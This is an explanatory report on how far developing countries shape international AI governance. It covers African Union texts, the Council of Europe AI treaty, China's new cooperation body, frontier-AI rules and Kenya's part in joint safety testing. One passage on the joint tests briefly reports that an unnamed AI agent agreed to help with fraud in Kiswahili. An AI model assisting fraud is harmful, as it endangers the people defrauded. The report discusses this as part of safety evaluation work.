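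## Do smaller groupings give developing countries more weight?

Smaller groupings give developing countries more control over texts about their own regions, but so far little extra influence over rules for frontier AI. African governments have a continental strategy and a joint declaration, but they still join other agreements individually. Argentina, Mexico and Peru helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty but have not signed it. China's new organisation had 38 founding members by November 2026, but official summaries of its founding agreement do not include details of how those members will vote.

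| Route | Who drafts | Who votes | Who pays | What a state without a strategy gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy and Africa Declaration | African experts and governments | African governments | Nobody is obliged to | A policy it has already endorsed and can quote |
| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-members | The parties, but only Council members approve amendments | The Council, with contributions from non-members | A list of legal duties, once the treaty is in force |
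| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it, other countries' part is unclear | Official summaries omit the rule | Official summaries omit the budget | Contacts and joint projects (China's training offer is wider) |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Finland and Norway launched it | Nobody | Nobody | A public position on frontier AI |

### What African governments have agreed among themselves

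Ministers from African Union member states endorsed the union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Ghana in July 2024. Dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it, according to Okolo and Raji. The strategy aims to spread the benefits of AI, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, and encourage cooperation with companies and between countries.

Its treatment of risk differs most from what other governments have written. The European Union's AI Act grades uses of AI by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable. The African strategy sorts risks by kind:

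- **Environmental:** electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water
- **System-level:** bias, discrimination and poor data protection
- **Structural:** unemployment, gender inequality, intellectual property and unequal access to AI
- **Risks to African values:** misinformation, threats to democracy and human rights, and the loss of indigenous knowledge

Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to damage foreign companies have done in Africa, such as pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. None of the four categories is specifically about frontier AI, and African national strategies also largely neglect it.

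A government with no strategy of its own mainly gains a text it can quote. A small foreign ministry that needs a position on data centres' water use can adopt one that African ministers have already endorsed. But the document is non-binding, and it does not determine which ministry in Lilongwe or Bangui responds to a summit invitation.

The continental strategy is also hard to turn into law. A 2023 Nigerian AI bill requires risk assessments but does not grade risks by severity, which Okolo and Raji consider a weakness. The strategy doesn't grade risks either, so it could not fill that gap.

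The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence followed in April 2025, at a summit in Kigali. It has the endorsement of 49 of the African Union's 55 member states, and it proposes a $60 billion fund for AI from public, private and philanthropic sources. Only 17 African countries had adopted a national AI strategy a year later, by the OECD's count, and only 15 have ever endorsed an AI summit declaration:

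49 − 17 = at least 32 endorsed the Africa Declaration without an adopted strategy

49 − 15 = at least 34 endorsed it without ever endorsing a summit declaration

African governments are willing to sign AI agreements. About 89% of them endorsed the Kigali text, compared with 22% for the New Delhi Declaration ten months later. Both texts are non-binding, so legal risk cannot explain the difference. African governments probably found the Kigali text closer to their priorities, and the Kigali meeting may also have been easier to attend.

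### Does any regional bloc negotiate as one?

African governments have not turned their shared text into a common position internationally. The African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement in February 2025, but only seven African governments did. A year later, 12 African governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but the Commission is not listed among the endorsers. If these governments had agreed a common position, they would probably have all signed or all stayed out, as the EU's members did in Paris.

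The EU had a procedure for consulting its members before the New Delhi summit, but there is no sign that the African Union has used a similar one for an AI agreement. The African Union could develop one, because it has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023 and already needs a common position there.

The best-documented case of developing countries bargaining over AI from one agreed position is the G77 at the United Nations, which is a large grouping.

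A common African position on frontier AI would be hard to write, because South Africa wants guardrails and Nigeria objects to putting the risks first. The two governments could easily agree on cheaper computing power. They might disagree on whether developers should have to delay a model's release for safety tests, and a joint text would then have to leave that question out.

Latin America has similar problems. Governments from the region met in Santiago in October 2023 and adopted a declaration on ethical AI, with support from UNESCO, that envisaged a regional council. It is non-binding, like the African texts. Since then, several governments have chosen different partners. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela helped found China's organisation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and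 Panama joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance. A country can belong to both, so the two groups do not strictly divide the region. But Chile, which hosted the Santiago meeting, now has commitments to Washington that Brazil does not share.

### The Council of Europe convention

Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay were among the 11 non-members that negotiated the convention. Of these five, only Uruguay had signed by October 2026. The World Bank classes Uruguay and now Costa Rica as high-income, which leaves Argentina, Mexico and Peru as the developing countries in the group, and none of them had signed.

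Non-members that helped draft the convention gained one definite advantage, the right to sign it straight away. Other non-members can join only after it enters into force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites them with the unanimous consent of the parties. The convention was not yet in force in October 2026, so Ghana could not have joined then, while Mexico could have signed at any time.

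It is much harder to tell whether the five countries changed the text, because the public record does not seem to link any clause to a proposal from one of them.

The convention's final text is not enough to tell which country asked for a provision. The rules for private companies are an example. In the copy circulated by the Council of the EU, Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it must declare how it intends to do this. Peru might like this flexibility because its regulators have few staff, while the United States, which also took part in the negotiations, might like it because it has powerful AI companies.

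Once the convention takes effect, its parties will meet in a conference. They must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year, so the first countries to ratify will help decide how later ones vote. Members of the Council keep an advantage because any party can propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers, where non-members have no seat, must approve it. Every party must then accept the amendment before it takes effect, so even a small non-member can veto it. Non-members contribute to the cost of the conference.

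Members of the Council therefore have more power than non-members that helped draft the treaty. Georgia and Moldova, both developing countries, are members and signed it in September 2024. They already have a vote in the Committee of Ministers and will also have one in the conference if they ratify the treaty.

This treaty would give a state without a national AI strategy firmer guidance than a declaration would. The state would have to, for example, provide remedies for people harmed by AI systems and assess risks to human rights, and a ministry could use those duties as the outline of a law. But a government that lacks the staff to write a strategy may also lack the staff to write that law. This could be one reason why governments that helped negotiate the treaty have not signed it. Another possible reason is a change of government, as in Argentina.

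### Who joined China's organisation

The 29 countries that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 included 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. By 9 November the total was 38, according to Xinhua, so one more country must have signed in between.

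At least 13 of the 38 are therefore African. More than twice as many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but only 12 of them are African. At least ten of the organisation's developing-country founders have never endorsed an AI summit declaration: Belarus, Cameroon, Dominica, Georgia, Laos, Pakistan, Sudan, Togo, Venezuela and Viet Nam.

Countries could join without a national AI strategy. Of the six African founders that are easy to identify, Egypt and Ethiopia had adopted a strategy, Togo was still preparing one, and Cameroon, Sudan and Tanzania were not on the OECD's list. Countries could also join without sending a delegation, as Dominica, Sudan and Tanzania did by signing through their ambassadors to China.

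Easy entry has the same drawback here as at the summits. The countries that signed at the end of July joined a finished text, so a government can be a "founding member" without having helped write it.

### Who controls the organisation

China proposed the organisation in July 2025, and AsiaOne reports that no country had formally announced its membership until the signing a year later. Other governments may well have negotiated the text in private, but there is little public evidence of what they changed. Kazakhstan published the draft, and Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that the public could comment until 15 July. The signing was the next day, so a serious public objection would have come too late to change an agreement between 29 countries.

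The agreement covers the organisation's aims, structure, decision-making procedure and membership, according to a July report by Xinhua. That report does not explain what the procedure is, how the organisation chooses its leader or who pays for it. It mentions "sovereign equality", which suggests one vote for each country, but the phrase is also compatible with decisions by consensus or with a small council that does most of the work. A member's weight depends heavily on which of these it is. With one vote each and a simple majority, the 13 African founders could block a proposal with only six other countries:

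38 ÷ 2 = 19 votes, enough to deny a proposal a majority

If decisions need consensus, a single African government could block one, but so could China.

Nobody has had much chance to use these powers yet. In November China was still working to get the organisation running. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry called China the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and has to notify the Chinese government, according to Vesti.ru (2026), a Russian state news site.

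The organisation covers civilian AI. Xinhua lists the organisation's priorities as capacity building, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governance. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that put capacity building first in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first.

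Safety is among the organisation's stated aims, but Xinhua also reports that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. The effect of this promise depends largely on who decides which constraints are necessary. It would suit a government that wants to develop AI without outside limits, but it fits less well with the limits on future capabilities that Pakistan, a founding member, requested at the Security Council two months later.

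### The 5,000 training places

President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi also promised an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries and AI cooperation centres with regional groupings, including the African Union and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States.

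If China divided the training places equally among the other 128 developing countries in the UN, each would get:

5,000 ÷ 128 = about 39 places over five years, or 8 a year

Training eight people a year would be a noticeable gain for a small state, but the places may go to engineers, students or company staff instead of officials. The benefit would also depend on what the courses teach. A course on installing Chinese models would help a ministry use AI, while a course on testing them would help it judge a supplier's promises and take part in safety talks.

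The offer is for developing countries in general, not only members of the organisation. A government can therefore accept training without joining, and joining may not get it any extra places. The planned centres could give regional bodies more to do on AI, though China, as the provider, would negotiate with each of them.

This offer is small compared with the $3 billion fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Its advantage is that one government has publicly taken responsibility for it and set a period for delivering it.

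### A real seat or dependence on the host?

Chinese state media present the organisation as a response to the exclusion of developing countries. CGTN (2026) describes it as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. A commentary in China's Economic Daily (2026) argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and cites China's quick ratification as evidence of its sincerity. It is reasonable to argue that the organisation gives developing countries access to a forum, since Cameroon and Laos have joined it but signed none of the summit texts. While the rules on voting and money remain unclear, the case that it gives them power is weaker.

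In a July 2026 discussion, some policy specialists described the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western members, few African ones, and few senior signatories outside large emerging economies. Tanner and colleagues summarise the discussion without naming the speakers.

They were wrong about Africa, at least by the usual measures, since African countries made up 34% of the original signatories, compared with 28% of UN members. But they were right that there were few commitments. The firmest promises in Shanghai, such as the training places, were China's own and did not depend on the organisation. The same discussion included the suggestion that China does more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models, which anyone can download without joining an organisation, than through diplomacy.

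Members' dependence on China is a more serious worry than how the organisation looks. China proposed the organisation, provides its headquarters and receives the other members' notices of acceptance, all of which is normal for a host country. The risk would be greater if China also paid most of the budget and supplied most of the technology, because small members would then have a lot to lose by disagreeing with it. A published budget, a leader from another country, or a vote that China lost would each be evidence against such dependence.

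Members have not had to choose one side, however. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Madiyev among the signatories in Shanghai three weeks later. Xinhua confirms that membership does not restrict cooperation with third parties.

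This is a sensible way for a middle-sized country to protect itself. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members want reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5. A country with a second supplier has less to fear from a similar order. It could also use each power's offer to seek better terms from the other, but this is easier for Kazakhstan, which has minerals, energy and a minister for AI, than for countries such as Togo, which have much less to offer either side.

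Some participants in the July discussion feared that the two groupings would together divide AI governance further into American and Chinese camps. That would hurt countries that want common safety rules, because a rule that only one camp accepts leaves out about half of the main developers.

### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

The fourth route is the only one mainly about frontier AI. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most capable models. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, the two countries asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and for governments to explore creating an international institution.

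These reports give Norway's figure of 22 leaders who supported the appeal at its launch, but do not name the leaders. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counts 21 countries. The figures may differ because one leader represents an organisation rather than a country, or because a government joined late or withdrew.

Neither account names the developing countries among the supporters. At least one supporter is almost certainly a developing country, since The Hague Insider lists Africa among the supporters' regions and every African UN member except Seychelles is a developing country. Without the names, it is impossible to tell whether the appeal attracted governments that had already asked for limits, such as South Africa, or governments that had not.

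A leader can support the appeal without a national AI strategy, a budget or a testing institute, so it is easy for a poor country to use it to take a position on frontier AI. The African Union's strategy does little to help countries do this. But the appeal gives supporters no vote, and two rich countries launched it. Neither the United States nor China, whose governments have the most control over frontier developers, has joined.

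The proposed institution could matter more to developing countries than the appeal itself. If governments begin to design it, they will have to decide who can see test results, whether every member has a vote and who pays for evaluators. A developing country that takes part in those first discussions could ask for its own experts to see the results, instead of joining later and having to accept whatever access the founders had agreed.

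## Do the agreements these countries join bind the developers of frontier AI?

No. The declarations that developing countries have endorsed at the AI summits place no duties on companies. The rules that apply to frontier developers come mainly from the European Union, the US government and three US states. China, which the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income, also regulates its own developers. The only other developing country with a vote on any of these rules was Bulgaria, an EU member that became a high-income country weeks after the EU adopted its AI Act.

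A government can therefore influence the text of an agreement without influencing the companies. If Nepal had persuaded every government in New Delhi to accept a sentence in the declaration about testing models in Nepali, OpenAI would still have had no duty to run the test. A state with power over OpenAI would have had to put the sentence into law, or a large customer would have had to insist on the test.

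### The rules that reach developers

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Force | Who adopted it | Developing countries' formal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish frameworks for managing severe risks | Voluntary | The companies, with Britain and South Korea as hosts | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Document general-purpose models, assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones | Law, with fines | EU governments and the European Parliament | Bulgaria had a vote |
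| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days | Law, in force | State legislature and governor | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Law from January 2027 | State legislature and governor | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Law from January 2027 | State legislature and governor | None |
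| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | Voluntary on paper | The president | None |

The last column covers only formal roles, but foreign governments and researchers can also comment on draft laws. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and someone from a developing country may well have improved the text.

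The Seoul commitments are the only item in the table that came out of an AI summit. Velasco and colleagues note that the companies behind them came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. So at least one company from a developing country made the same promises as its American rivals, though this doesn't mean that a developing country's government helped write them.

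The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its head office is. The EU can also loosen its rules without outside approval. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August. A government such as Ghana's that had hoped to rely on European checks has to accept the new timetable.

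The American state laws are narrower. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, and many other governments may end up copying their definition.

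The federal arrangement is harder for outsiders to influence. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers, so foreign governments have no draft to comment on. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing. Separately, the US government's AI testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Although the federal arrangement is described as voluntary, the government ordered Anthropic to shut off its strongest models later in June.

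### Kenya's place in the testing network

Developing countries might still influence developers through technical work, because regulators need agreed ways to test a model. The main forum is the network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair, according to the Kenya News Agency. Britain now coordinates the network, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

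Kenya had no national AI strategy when it joined, but President Ruto had appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology eight months earlier. InterMedia, a journal on media and telecoms policy, describes Thigo's office as Kenya's diplomatic mission for emerging technologies. Appointing an envoy is much quicker than writing a strategy, and it may have been more useful in this case.

The network has published three joint tests. The report on the first, a 2024 pilot, names only the American, British and Singaporean institutes that led it. For the second, in February 2025, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the Kiswahili chapter of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The two models tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, which would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them.

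Kenya did more in the third test, on AI agents. The dataset descriptions by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, show how large a share of the fraud tasks it wrote:

13 + 28 + 6 + 18 + 4 + 10 = 79 fraud tasks, of which Kenya wrote 10 (13%)

Kenya's were the only tasks written for the exercise. The others came from existing datasets.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* compares every member's part in the three tests and separates deciding what to test from controlling the computers and model access that a test needs. Of the four institutes that added new material to the agent test without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. But Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running one in any of the three tests, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have agreed to specialise in languages and analysis.

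Kenya does not seem to have published its institute's staff numbers or budget. About four Kenyans are among the agent report's 70 contributors, compared with three from Japan. Sources differ on how established the institute is. In August 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* said that all the other members had a dedicated institute, which implies that Kenya did not. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, from November 2026, says that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya may have set up the institute between those dates.

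Funding could also affect the institute's independence. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational corporations. If the institute depends on the same sources, it could be testing the products of a company that helps fund it.

### What the tests could change

The joint tests had no direct consequences for developers. Seah and colleagues explain that the aim was to improve testing methods, and they identify the models only by letters. A company whose agent agreed to help with fraud in Kiswahili was not publicly named or required to fix the problem.

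In July 2026 the network completed its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators and does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. But the network's methods could matter later, because evaluators need to agree on what makes a test sound before a regulator can rely on their results. The EU's code of practice, for instance, already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

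Kenya's influence on the guidance is hard to see. The document builds mainly on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST (2026) said that the network's early consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's AI centre, and that the centre would keep advocating for US interests. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the three papers that accompany the guidance.

One NAAIMES recommendation, that evaluators check a sample of automated scores against human judgement, does fit Kenya's experience. The automated scorers in the agent test, which did badly in Kiswahili, disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the scoring model. But Japan had the same reason to ask for human checks, because disagreement in the second test was highest for Japanese, and such checks are standard advice anyway.

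The guidance also leaves open whether cheaper tests that use less computing power count as good practice. This matters far more to Kenya than to the UK, because if the network decides that only expensive tests are credible, an institute without its own computers will have to keep relying on other members.

There are other technical ways to take part in AI safety. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile phone industry's association, contains 4,216 verified safety tests in African languages and mixtures of languages. More than 300 people contributed without needing a government's invitation. Eswatini, which has neither adopted an AI strategy nor signed any summit text, has opened a centre for AI standards. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the centre is meant to reduce dependence on outside assessments.

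### Who advises the International AI Safety Report?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. (It is separate from the UN's Scientific Panel.)

The 30 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul texts each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. Eleven of the 30 were developing countries: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* highlights the Rwandan, Nigerian and Kenyan advisers.

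This is probably the most useful thing these countries gained from an early invitation. They held more than a third of the governments' seats on the panel, compared with one place in ten in the testing network.

It is much less clear whether their advisers changed anything. The independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its contents, so they did not have to follow the panel's advice. The panel's comments do not seem to be public. The report cites work on African language technology, African digital diplomacy and a $1 billion investment in Kenya, which African advisers may have suggested, but the writers could easily have found those sources themselves.

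The report's 2026 edition, which experts presented in Kenya that September, makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Kimaiyo in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. Even so, the report has come closer to binding developers than any summit declaration. In the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, specialists said that California's rules on reporting incidents draw partly on the report, and that the report's main categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. A Rwandan adviser who got a risk added to the report could therefore, in principle, have affected what companies must disclose in California, though no such case is documented.

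### A first step or a distraction?

Supporters of declarations see them as a necessary first step towards binding rules. Some evidence supports this view. The EU's code of practice built on commitments from the early summits, according to Velasco and colleagues. Californian law also drew on the Safety Report.

But "necessary" is too strong. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the first summit, and California also drew on its own report. Both governments already had power over developers when they turned voluntary ideas into law. Nothing suggests that the rules would have been stricter if 20 more developing countries had signed the Bletchley text.

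The opposing view is that declarations take up small delegations' time while others make the decisions. Chesterman partly agrees, arguing that a few private companies make many of the most important choices about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it, but also stresses that states keep great power over markets and companies. The decisions that bind developers are indeed made elsewhere, mostly in Brussels, Beijing, Washington and a few US state capitals.

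People who call these agreements a distraction rarely say what the diplomats should do instead. A Gambian official who skipped the New Delhi summit would still have had no vote on California's AI laws. Signing also takes little time, though months of working groups and consultations can come before it.

Countries would probably use that time better by seeking a lasting role, such as a seat on the Safety Report's panel or in the testing network. The New Delhi declaration offered its newcomers much less of a lasting role. Kenya is now preparing a more ambitious AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and other countries. Australia and Britain regulate large, rich markets, so companies would have to take notice if the two countries put the text into national law. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya's wider work on AI safety focuses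 particularly on protecting children.

Some governments also meet the companies directly. France brought India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt into the June 2026 G7 summit, which the heads of several AI companies attended. In July, Rwanda's president helped launch a commission that brings leaders of countries such as Nigeria, Namibia and Togo together with executives from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's priority is getting people online, which is useful but has little to do with controlling frontier AI. Kenya signed a cooperation declaration with Anthropic in September (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). None of these contacts has yet produced a documented change in how a company builds or releases its models.

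### Buying power and domestic law

A government can also put conditions in a contract. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot until the supplier shows how it performs on safety tests in local languages, and could ask for results on the GSMA's benchmark. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

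Few developing countries buy enough to make such a threat. A supplier might rather lose a contract in Malawi than change its product, which would leave the ministry without a chatbot. Buying jointly would help, but the ministries would first have to agree on what they want.

Domestic law has a better record of binding developers than these agreements do. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta, which develops the Llama models, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or be fined 50,000 reais for each day it didn't comply. Meta suspended some of its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated. On 30 August the authority lifted the ban after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to refuse this use of their data.

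This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the summit texts, because the company changed what it did after a dated order. Brazil used an ordinary data protection law and needed no international agreement. Other countries already have similar laws. Kenya, for example, has no dedicated AI law, but the International Science Council notes that the country relies on a 2019 Data Protection Act.

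Brazil had advantages that most developing countries lack. Meta has well over 100 million users there, which made leaving unattractive, and the authority had enough staff to pursue the case. But the order protected only people in Brazil. Meta could still train its models on other countries' data, and the authority had no power over how capable those models became.

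## What has turned attendance into influence in other negotiations?

Small and poor states have had the most influence where they pooled their staff, agreed on one demand and made it early. Keeping the same delegates for years probably helps too. Paying for travel has done less. It raised attendance at food standards meetings, but developing countries supplied little scientific data and few joined the working groups. AI diplomacy has training courses, some travel money and one strong coalition, the G77. Apparently no one has published an evaluation of whether the courses or the money changed what any country achieved.

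### Who speaks at the United Nations

Most international organisations give every member the same right to speak, but some members use it far more than others. In a sample of 520 negotiations, powerful states and those with wide-ranging interests spoke most. Small states gained least from equal rights when they had no regional group to rely on and their governments at home could not prepare positions. One diplomat described asking the capital for instructions and watching the discussion in New York go ahead before the minister replied.

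These figures measure speaking, not influence. Small states have sometimes had considerable influence in the European Union, the UN and the World Trade Organization. They tend to do best where each state has one vote or every state must agree, and when they concentrate on a few subjects.

Small delegations have little choice but to concentrate on a few issues. In *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, a study of the size of national delegations from 1993 to 2016, Vlcek notes that the Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, more than a small delegation can cover.

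Small states partly make up for this by keeping their ambassadors in place longer. Germany and the United States typically rotate their diplomats every two to four years, while Liechtenstein's ambassador has been at the UN for more than 20 years. In an article from Lehigh University, the researcher Arias suggests that long service helps diplomats build networks, learn the subject and master the rules of procedure. A poor country can copy this cheaply. But governments may also keep their best ambassadors longest, so some of the benefit may come from talent rather than time in the post.

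The International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) recommends becoming a recognised expert on one subject and offering to chair negotiations, since other governments may find a small state less threatening. Costa Rica and El Salvador have both done this in the UN's AI talks. However, a chair who pushes a national demand soon loses the other delegations' trust.

### One demand from the small islands

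The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is the best-known case of weak states acting together. Its members have contributed almost nothing to climate change, but some could disappear because of it. Betzold's *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010) assumes that negotiations depend largely on power, and examines how far, and by what means, a group with so little of it could affect the climate talks from 1990 to 1997.

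The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) won reserved seats for small island states on the bodies of the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, and later helped get governments to consider limiting warming to 1.5°C. It succeeded largely because its members were united. A country with two delegates could rely on another member to cover meetings held at the same time, and the group spoke for dozens of governments at once.

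AOSIS also wrote early. In 1994 it put forward the first draft of a protocol, which would have made rich countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed three years later, required a cut of about 5% by 2008–2012. The European Union had wanted 15%. If the starting point is the convention's earlier aim of returning to 1990 levels, and the differences in gases and deadlines are ignored, preference attainment gives both the same score:

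AOSIS: |20 − 0| − |20 − 5| = 5

European Union: |15 − 0| − |15 − 5| = 5

The score cannot separate the islands' influence from that of a much stronger ally. The reserved seats are better evidence of the islands' influence, because few larger countries had reason to ask for them.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) found it harder to stay united as the climate talks grew. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, compared the positions and activity of the group and its members in 1995–2000, 2001–2005 and 2006–2011. The group became less active in relative terms. Its members still agreed on cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, but agreed less on forests. The group still remained cohesive and important in the talks.

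Pooling did not end the shortage of people. An article from Observatoire Multilatéralisme on the talks about loss and damage (the harm caused by climate change) finds that small delegations still limited what island states could do there.

### Paid travel to food standards meetings

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards. In 2004 its two parent agencies, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), began using a fund to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend Codex meetings. The fund aimed to increase the number of countries that attended, the number that came with prepared positions, and the amount of scientific data they contributed.

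By the end of 2009 the fund had received $9.3 million and supported 1,168 participants from 129 countries. In a 2010 report, FAO judged that the fund had achieved its first aim, made progress on the second and achieved little on the third. The report used attendance records, documents, and interviews conducted in West Africa and Latin America.

| Codex meetings | Developing members attending | Industrialised members attending |
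|---|---|---|
| General committees, 2000–2003 | 17% | 60–70% |
| General committees, 2006–2008 | 25–27% | 60–70% |
| Separate working groups, 2008 | Under 10% | 30–45% |

The last row matters most for influence, because working groups work out the details of a text before all members see it. Attendance still had some value. Members may comment on drafts in writing, but some governments complained that committees ignored comments from absent countries. FAO suspected that some of these governments had lost the argument. The Commission treats silence as consent when it adopts a standard.

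A few developing countries did set the agenda at Codex. In 2008 Ghana started a revision of the guidelines on supplementary foods for older infants and young children, and Paraguay began new work on the sweetener stevioside. Ghana often sent three to five delegates, while most West African countries sent two, and it had an effective national Codex office. Paid travel may have helped Ghana, but other countries had the same support and started nothing.

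FAO called the lack of food safety policies and strategies in most countries a major reason for the lack of concrete results. This is the best evidence from another field that a national strategy matters, though it is a judgement based on interviews, not a comparison of countries with and without a strategy. The parallel with AI is also loose, because a working food safety system produces measurements that a delegate can present, such as pesticide residues in a country's crops, while most AI strategies produce nothing similar.

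Continuity was also a problem. Many governments rotated their delegates, and trained staff moved to other jobs. Support also ended after three to seven years, depending on a country's income. By 2010, 23 countries had reached their limit, 16 of them in Latin America, and some of these then attended less often. Uruguay kept attending because a national laboratory and its meat institute paid.

In 2008 Nestlé financed delegates from Mali. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, which covers Codex's nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019, describes industry participation in national delegations as seemingly common. If an AI developer paid for a ministry delegate's plane ticket, it would raise the same question about whom the delegate represents.

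The same study found that 134 of the 189 Codex members attended the nutrition committee during those years, but middle- and high-income countries still took part more than poor ones. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* also finds poorer countries under-represented, but credits them with prompting meaningful debate when they attended, for example on companies using one product to promote another. It reports that the fund sought $40 million over its first 12 years and received $18 million.

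The final evaluation of the first Codex Trust Fund, conducted from June 2014 to February 2015 and published by WHO's evaluation unit (WHO, 2015), found that the fund had substantially increased participation (*Public health round-up*, 2015). The fund's manager then said that the remaining obstacles were domestic, including weak national offices and a lack of political support. A second fund therefore shifted from paying for travel to strengthening those offices, with 43 projects in 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius credits the second fund with more proposals, national positions and data from poorer countries (*Codex Trust Fund*), but this is the organisers' own account.

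The second fund was meant to last until 2027. It relied entirely on donors, and by late 2025 it was closing for lack of money, according to Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*.

### Women in the UN cyber talks

Since 2020 a group of rich countries has paid for women diplomats, mostly from small and developing states, to join UN negotiations on cybersecurity. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which handles the logistics, reports in *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship* that the current edition has supported over 120 women from 55 states. Fellows sit in their own national delegations and can return for several sessions. They also train shortly before they negotiate. In 2025 the UN's disarmament research institute taught 40 of them for four days, and the final session began four days later (UNIDIR, 2025).

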